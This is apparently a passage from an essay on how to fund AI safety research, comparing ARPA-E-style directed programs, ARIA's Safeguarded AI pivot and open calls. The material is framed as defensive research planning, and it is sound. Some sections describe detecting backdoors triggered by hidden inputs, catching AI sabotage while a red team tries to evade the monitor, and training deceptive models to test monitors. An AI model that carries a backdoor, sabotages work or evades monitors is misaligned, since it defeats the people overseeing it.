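ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards in its theory call but ultimately listed 22 projects. Universities host 16 of them, and independent researchers or small organizations host the other six. Six of the 22 project titles mention categories or category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine. None of Coefficient's 21 areas includes this kind of mathematics, so a directed agenda can widen a field as well as narrow it.

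The theorists also had more freedom than "directed" suggests. Dalrymple gave them a list of problems but welcomed related ones, and he expected them to change course every quarter or even every month. He planned to judge them largely by how much they built on each other's work. That is an unusually direct way to reward projects that are worth more together, although it might also encourage researchers to cite each other unnecessarily.

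The other parts had their own calls. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) advertised £14.2 million for three to six teams of software developers. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for ten teams in the first applications call and planned a second phase worth £8.4 million. It chose nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). For machine learning, ARIA planned to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, then give £18 million to a single nonprofit.

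### How the plan changed

After Dalrymple published the thesis, experts told him he needed to understand industry's needs early, so he made a small initial change by moving the first applications call from last to second.

ARIA then called off the selection for the £18 million machine learning award, removing almost a third of the original budget plan. It did so around October 1, 2025, the deadline it had set for the award (ARIA, 2025). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities he had planned to fund. When he told colleagues that he would probably reject every team, one asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", an option that hadn't occurred to him.

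ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It then canceled the £8.4 million second phase of applications in areas such as energy and medicine, and decided to concentrate on cybersecurity. ARIA said fast progress had disproved the original plan's assumption that developers might not make dangerous AI models openly available. Together, the two canceled phases had made up about 45 percent of the program's £59 million.

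Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the program from the beginning, has replaced him. Ammann published a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She thinks early international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and wants to make society more resilient instead. AI models can now write software much faster than people can check it, so the program aims to use AI to prove that important software is secure.

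ARIA based the new call on the expectation that AI would keep improving. Teams work in eight-week sprints so that they can continually reset their ambitions, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. A separate team tries to break whatever they build. ARIA has given £22 million to eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. It also opened a rolling call, which offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA reviews those proposals every quarter and may fund none of them.

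### Committing to an agenda when AI moves quickly

In 2024 very few people were working on AI systems with mathematical guarantees, so Dalrymple had found what ARPA-E calls white space. But companies were making general-purpose AI models better at almost everything, and their progress began to fill part of that space without ARIA's help. In a fast-moving field, a funder also needs to ask whether general progress will solve a problem before its own projects can.

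The theory and tools lasted much better. Ammann's thesis still calls for a common mathematical language that can describe many kinds of systems and several kinds of uncertainty, in terms very close to Dalrymple's. Better AI made the planned machine learning work less necessary, but it makes these tools more useful because it can produce more proofs for them to check. Before committing money, a funder could sort the parts of an agenda by how AI progress would affect them, and leave until last those it might make redundant.

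Funding in phases also limited the losses. ARIA had paid for planning but hadn't committed the £18 million, so it could move the money without breaking any contracts. The applicants lost the most. If ARIA paid five teams, the most it had planned to, they would have spent a total of 17.5 months on proposals for an award that no longer existed, although ARIA paid for that time. The nine application teams could finish their work, but most had to give up hope of a second phase. One of them had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and was already building models with industrial partners.

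An open call would have reduced this kind of waste but not prevented it. A project on similar machine learning methods would have become less useful just as quickly, but it would have been one project among many, and applicants in the next round could have taken the latest models into account without anyone rewriting a thesis. However, an open call usually has no one whose job is to notice that a whole line of work is out of date.

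ARIA changed direction fairly fast for a government agency, with a new thesis and a new call within eight months of the canceled deadline. It is too early to say whether the change was right. The program runs until the end of 2027, and the claim that the change was right comes mainly from the people who decided on it.

### Waiting for proposals or starting projects

EA Funds makes the most direct case for open applications. It argues that much early funding begins with a funder's view of what should exist, which works well for ideas the funder already has in mind. Accepting applications from anyone should turn up projects nobody thought to request, and EA Funds expects these to be a meaningful share of its best grants. The staff could easily test this forecast by listing the projects they want to see before each quarter starts, then counting how many of their best grants were not on the list.

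Coefficient Giving, by contrast, now spends more time identifying important gaps in AI safety work, recruiting someone to fill each one and helping them start. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, posted in May 2026, one of its staff wrote that it has received no good applications for many such gaps. Examples include a credible scorecard for AI companies and technology to verify agreements about AI. To free staff for this work, Coefficient closed one of its requests for proposals, probably the one on AI governance, which it lists as closed.

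This is even more directed than an ARPA-E focused program, because the funder chooses both the problem and the person. It also takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. One commenter, who has sometimes evaluated grants for another AI safety funder, asked why Coefficient would have trouble spending its money when several good organizations could each use another $10 million. The reply was that some of these organizations wanted a wider range of donors, others were waiting for a review, and much of the new staff's time would go to finding gaps and founders.

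A large budget also pushes a funder away from small open grants. Coefficient tells job applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. At the LTFF's average grant of $40,000, that would be 750 grants a year. At the LTFF's 19 percent selection rate, the grantmaker would have to review nearly 3,900 applications, or about 16 every working day.

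## How far the energy evidence applies to AI safety research

ARPA-E mostly funds devices that engineers can measure and companies might sell. AI safety research often has no way to measure its results and no market for them, and AI changes faster than energy technology. How well the energy evidence transfers depends on five conditions: measurable targets, enough researchers, enough time to finish the work, grant applications that still take effort to write, and people who will use the results without misusing them.

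### Targets

Reviewers in MOSAIC, ARPA-E's solar program, could compare designs because everybody agrees on how to measure efficiency and cost. A few safety problems allow the same treatment. One is finding a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that somebody has trained into an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. A funder could set the target like this:

1. A testing team trains 200 models and plants a backdoor in half of them.
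2. Applicants run their detection methods without knowing which models are which.
3. A method succeeds if it catches at least 90 of the 100 backdoored models, wrongly flags at most five clean ones, and costs less than $1,000 per model.

The numbers are invented, but a program director could agree on real ones at a workshop, as ARPA-E does. Testing would also be quicker than in most energy research. A battery team may have to estimate years of wear from a much shorter trial, while a testing team could probably score a backdoor detector in days. For problems like this, a focused program may suit AI safety even better than it suits energy.

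A precise target can still be a bad one. If only one in 1,000 models in real use had a backdoor, a detector that just met the target would wrongly flag about 50 clean models for each backdoored one it examined. It might also catch backdoors planted by the testing team's method but miss those planted by a clever attacker. MOSAIC's target had less of this problem, because a module's efficiency in sunlight is close to what a buyer cares about.

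Safety problems vary a lot in how well a funder could specify them today:

| Problem | Possible target | How good the target is |
|---|---|---|
| Finding planted backdoors | Share caught at a fixed rate of false alarms | Good |
| Proving that software lacks a certain kind of flaw | A proof that a simple program can check | Good |
| Catching sabotage by an AI model | Share caught while another team tries to evade the monitor | Fairly good |
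| Explaining what happens inside a model | How well the explanation predicts behavior in new cases | Partial |
| Supervising AI systems smarter than people | How well a weak model supervises a stronger one on tasks with known answers | Partial |
| Knowing whether a model would pursue harmful goals if it could get away with it | No agreed measure | None yet |

The partial targets need the most care because a team can improve its score for supervising a slightly stronger model without getting any closer to supervising one far more capable than people.

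An open call seems well suited to a problem with no measure of success, since applicants can propose their own approach, but reviewers may still prefer whatever is easiest to measure. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares two imaginary projects on AI-driven news systems. One studies a widely used English-language system and already has data and preliminary results. The other studies a small language with no dataset and no agreed measure of success, so the first year might go into making research possible. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if panels always choose that way, the small language will stay poorly studied for lack of earlier research.

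The same could easily happen in an open call for safety research, where a proposal to build a backdoor detector would compete with one to work out what it means for a model to have a goal. A funder that wants better measures may therefore have to ask for them. ARPA-E did something similar when it paid eight teams to build instruments that several fusion experiments could share. The first directed safety program on a poorly defined problem could aim to produce a test, and a later call could seek the solution.

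### The pool of researchers

AI safety is a small field, though its exact size is unknown. *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*, an online discussion, cites an estimate of about 400 people in 2022, covering both technical research and governance. In 2025, the same person estimated 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in other work. If the technical field has kept growing at the 28 percent a year in the earlier model, it now has about 770 full-time equivalents. The estimator suspects that academic research has grown faster than the new organizations that are easiest to count, so the true total could be much higher.

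The small size of the AI safety field weakens the information argument for open calls. A grantmaker could spend an hour with each of 600 researchers in 15 weeks of full-time work. Researchers may not share their best ideas, but the grantmaker would at least learn who they are and what they work on.

A broad call is more valuable for reaching people whom no grantmaker would think to interview. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in 2025. That exceeds the estimated number of full-time technical safety researchers in the world, many of whom work for AI companies and had little reason to apply. The call therefore reached many people the estimate didn't include, either because they came from outside the field or because the estimate missed a lot of academics.

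General science funders reach some of them too. The European Research Council (ERC) funds projects that researchers propose in any subject. Its list of new Starting Grants, which go to early-career researchers, includes a project by Ilija Bogunovic at the University of Basel on aligning language models with people who have differing preferences (ERC, 2026). This is a single example, and its topic is not closely related to preventing AI systems from escaping human control.

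A directed call may work well for bringing in people from other fields if somebody first translates the safety problem into their field's terms. ARIA's theory call attracted specialists in category theory by asking them to use what they already knew. The NIH evidence suggests that it costs a great deal to move scientists away from their past work, and the Air Force's narrow topics drew many of the same companies repeatedly. But a mathematician or economist, unlike a biologist with a laboratory full of specialized equipment, can start on a safety problem with little more than a computer. Translating the problem takes a program director who understands both fields, and there are probably few of them.

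A broad call brings in good ideas that researchers already want to pursue, but these may not fill the gaps that a funder such as Coefficient Giving considers most important.

### Speed

ARPA-E's schedule suits technologies that take decades to mature, but AI progress overtook part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI plan in less than two years.

A simple calculation shows how much delay could matter. Suppose that in any year there is a probability *q* that general AI progress makes a project's result redundant. The chance that the result is still useful after *t* years is

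(1 − *q*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

The table applies this to three schedules. Decisions under the rolling call take three months, and the award pays for a year of work. The focused program takes a year to design and fill, three months to negotiate awards and three years to carry out. In the OPEN round, a researcher with a new idea waits 18 months on average for the next call, then 11 months for a decision and three for negotiation, before starting three years of work.

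| | Years from start to result | Still useful if *q* is 10% | Still useful if *q* is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling call, one-year project | 1.25 | 88% | 70% |
| Focused program | 4.25 | 64% | 29% |
| OPEN round | 5.7 | 55% | 20% |

Nobody knows the value of *q*, and it must differ between topics. But the calculation shows that an open call isn't necessarily the fastest option. ARPA-E's open route is the slowest of the three, because most of an applicant's wait comes before the call opens.

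Project length matters about as much as the wait. At a *q* of 25 percent, cutting OPEN projects from three years to one would raise the figure from 20 to 35 percent, while a rolling call that funded three-year projects would raise it to 39 percent. A safety funder that accepted applications all year but copied ARPA-E's long awards would therefore fix only half of the problem.

Short grants, however, push researchers toward work they can finish in a year, and a new theory of how to supervise very capable AI might take five. Some work also becomes more valuable as AI improves, such as the proof-checking tools that ARIA kept. ARPA-E's go/no-go milestones are a reasonable compromise because they let a funder promise several years of money and still stop when the project no longer makes sense. For AI safety projects, the milestones would also need to test whether the newest AI models can already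 do the job, a check that ARPA-E's teams rarely need.

Large public funders will struggle to move this fast. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, aims to at least halve its processing times by 2031 (UKRI, 2026).

Rolling calls can also slow down suddenly. A fund that can review 80 applications a month keeps up when it receives 75. If applications rise by 60 percent, to 120 a month, the backlog grows by 40 every month. After a year, the backlog is 480 applications and a new applicant waits six months. Such an increase is plausible now that language models can help write applications.

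### Cheap applications

*FundingClaw* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that take a funder's template and write the whole proposal, from its rationale to its account of the applicant's previous work. People can check each stage but don't have to. The system uses a lot of computing and may struggle with unusual forms, but it is still far cheaper than writing a proposal by hand.

The NIH was among the first large funders to respond to the use of AI in grant applications. NIH (2025) reported that AI tools had let individual investigators submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. From September 25, 2025, it limited each investigator to six applications a year. It also no longer considers applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's original ideas.

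The limit did not solve the problem of volume. A year later, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reported more than 35,000 applications under review for one advisory round, above the previous record of 33,640, and the small-business deadlines had not yet passed. In most meetings, review panels would discuss only 30 to 35 percent of applications instead of about half. NIH had introduced this shorter procedure to clear a backlog from the 2025 government shutdown, then kept it because of the record numbers.

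A per-person cap on applications can't do much when the increase in applications comes from many people who each apply once or twice. The NIH expected its limit to affect relatively few investigators.

The research repository arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, faced a similar surge. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then only two years to nearly double again, to 40,363. On October 1, 2026, arXiv temporarily limited each person to two submissions per month. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the science blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting.

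Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose in October, to 42,152. But October has one more day than September, and the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent. The cap may have slowed the growth without reversing it, though one month is too short to tell.

AI researchers seem to be near the center of this surge. Avasthi (2026) writes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. She objects to the cap because it limits the science that enters the record to what volunteer moderators have time to handle. SocArXiv, a social science repository, took an even blunter approach. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that for about three months from November 2025 it turned away papers about AI models, tests of AI models and theories about the future of AI. A rule like that would exclude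 a good deal of AI safety research.

Paper counts are only indirect evidence about grants, but the ERC's recent figures are more direct. The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) reports 7,710 proposals for the latest Starting Grant call, up 60 percent in a year. According to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026), the ERC will make 373 awards, down from 421, so the success rate falls from nearly 9 percent to just under 5. Some panels, which used to assess 50 to 150 proposals, must now assess more than 250 and no longer have to discuss each one in depth.

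AI is probably not the main reason for that jump. The ERC had just widened eligibility to researchers up to ten years past their PhD, and cuts to national budgets had sent more people to European funders. Proposals for the ERC's Advanced Grants, which support established researchers, rose only 3.9 percent from the year before, to 3,458, although that was more than a third above 2024 (ERC, 2026). Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who studied application volumes at major funders, acknowledge in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* that nobody can yet say how much of the changes AI explains. They also predict that reviewers may soon have to choose almost arbitrarily among huge numbers of good submissions.

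### Why open calls should suffer more

An open call has no set topic, so almost anyone with a language model can enter. Its reviewers also rely more on how well an applicant argues that a problem matters, which is the part a language model can most easily improve. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) argues that polish loses its value as a sign of competence once it becomes easy to produce, but that reviewers keep rewarding it. Language models do help people who write poor English or have never seen a successful application, and an open call for newcomers should welcome that.

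More proposals improve the winners only if reviewers judge them almost as accurately as before. In the earlier calculation, the open call's winners were 0.80 standard deviations better than the average proposal. If the number of proposals doubles and the new ones are just as good, the call funds the top 0.5 percent instead of the top 1 percent, and the figure rises to 0.87. But if reviewing accuracy also falls from 0.3 to below about 0.28, the winners are worse than they were with half as many proposals.

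The effect on originality matters even more, because unfamiliar ideas are the main reason to hold an open call. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied confidential NIH and National Science Foundation (NSF) proposals from two large US universities and all the awards the two agencies published. They estimated how much of each abstract a language model had probably written, then measured how much the abstract's content differed from projects the agency had funded the year before.

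Proposals with more AI involvement were more similar to recently funded work, even when the researchers compared proposals by the same person. NSF awards with high AI involvement ranked about five percentile points lower for distinctiveness than those with low involvement, and NIH awards ranked about four points lower. Rewriting old abstracts with a language model barely changed their distinctiveness, so the difference seems to come from the ideas rather than the wording. Proposals with high AI involvement were also about four percentage points more likely to be funded at the NIH, but the NSF showed no clear difference.

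These are correlations, and people may turn to a language model when they are already writing a more routine proposal. The shift of five percentile points is also modest. Even so, a funder that holds an open call to find strange ideas should worry if applicants increasingly use the same few models to develop them.

Directed calls are also receiving many more proposals, however. At the European Innovation Council, proposals to the open Pathfinder call rose by 89 percent from 2024 to 2026, while proposals to the themed Challenges nearly tripled. Funders can also handle this pressure badly. In a UK cybersecurity call, an academic network used AI to reject half of the proposals before anyone read them, then agreed to reassess all the rejected proposals after a backlash, according to two Times Higher Education articles, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026)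 and *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026).

AI screening may eventually help. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested six models on 2,267 UK applications. The best model's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with an individual reviewer's, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers. The gap was much wider for members of the final panels, at 0.14 compared with 0.38 between two members. The models were fairly small, openly available ones, well behind today's best. But the human reviewers agreed only weakly with each other, so even a model that imitated them perfectly would be a poor judge of quality.

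UKRI is trying several other measures, including interviews for higher-risk awards and more *distributed peer review*, in which applicants review each other's proposals. Distributed review scales well with the number of applications because every new applicant is also a new reviewer. It may suit an open call better than a focused one, where applicants would score direct rivals for the same target. In a field as small as AI safety, many applicants would also know each other.

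In a directed call, a funder that has a test can ask applicants to submit a result instead of an essay, a defense that most open calls lack. For example, an applicant to the backdoor program could first run a detector on ten practice models. AI agents might do much of that work too, but their help would then improve the detector as well as the description of it.

### Buyers and misuse

An energy project can succeed by selling a product, but a safety method usually needs an AI developer to adopt it or a government to require it, and only a few companies build the most capable models. Some safety methods will sell because customers want AI systems that follow instructions and don't leak data. It is much harder to sell a monitor that makes every answer slower and more expensive to prevent a disaster that may never happen.

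In one important way, research is easier to adopt in AI safety than in energy. 1366 Technologies needed a factory to prove its silicon wafers, and Ambri needed years of engineering to turn a laboratory battery into a product. An AI developer can often try a new training method or test within weeks of reading the paper, and its competitors can read the same paper. The lack of money for large demonstrations, which held back many of ARPA-E's companies, should therefore be less of a problem in AI safety. Getting access to the latest models and to the engineers who run them may be a bigger one.

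A directed program can arrange this access before it asks for proposals. Its director could get a developer to agree on the test, provide a model and say in advance what result would persuade it to use the method. But SWITCHES, ARPA-E's power electronics program, had a clear market target and still failed to interest most of the large manufacturers. People at the developer who support the work can also leave, as happened when OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team.

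An open call could copy the Air Force's small first awards. A safety funder could pay researchers for three months to find an engineer at an AI company, or an official at a regulator, who would use their method. A foundation without the Air Force's buying power can't expect the same results, though. Private investment is a weaker sign of success in AI safety, because investors may back a company for its useful AI tools and care little about its safety research.

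Some safety research could do harm. To test whether a monitor can catch a deceptive AI model, researchers may need to train a deceptive model, and their method could help someone else build one. A collection of ways to bypass a model's safeguards is useful to criminals as well as to the model's developer. Most ARPA-E programs have less of this problem, since technologies like cheaper solar cells are hard to misuse.

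An open call will receive some risky ideas that its staff didn't expect, and they have to spot the danger in each proposal separately, which is harder when a panel has 250 proposals to read. The applicant and several reviewers will still know about a risky idea after the funder rejects it. The funder could request little technical detail in first-stage proposals, ask every applicant about possible misuse, and send worrying proposals to a specialist.

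In a directed program, the staff can plan for misuse before publishing the call. They can decide which results teams should share only with developers, or require a review before anyone releases a model. But a badly chosen program increases the danger, because ten teams might all be improving the same method of attack. Attackers could also learn from the call which weaknesses experts find most worrying.

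### The best case for each approach

The best argument for mostly open funding is that nobody knows which approach to AI safety will work, and too few people decide what gets funded. If Coefficient Giving's staff overlook something important, there may be no other large funder to pay for it. Open calls let hundreds of people question the funder's assumptions, and each new round brings in ideas that reflect the latest AI models.

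A supporter of directed funding would reply that the same few people still choose the winners. If Coefficient's staff don't understand an unfamiliar idea in a list of topics, they may not understand it in an open application either, especially when they have thousands to read. Having more funders, or giving outside experts money to distribute, would address that problem more directly. Open calls also leave gaps when nobody applies with a necessary project.

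The best argument for mostly directed funding is that AI safety has few researchers and perhaps little time. Some of the most useful work needs a test, a method that passes it, access to a powerful model and a developer willing to use the result, all at the same time. Independent applicants are unlikely to propose all four in the same round, but a program director can assemble them. The field is also small enough that the director can talk to nearly everyone relevant before choosing a target.

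The reply is that a director can assemble the parts perfectly and still choose the wrong problem, or one that AI progress soon overtakes, as happened to Dalrymple. The problems easiest to turn into targets may also be the ones that AI companies would solve anyway, since they have the same tests and more money. A director could then spend most of the budget on finding planted backdoors while hardly anyone studied whether a model has harmful goals of its own.
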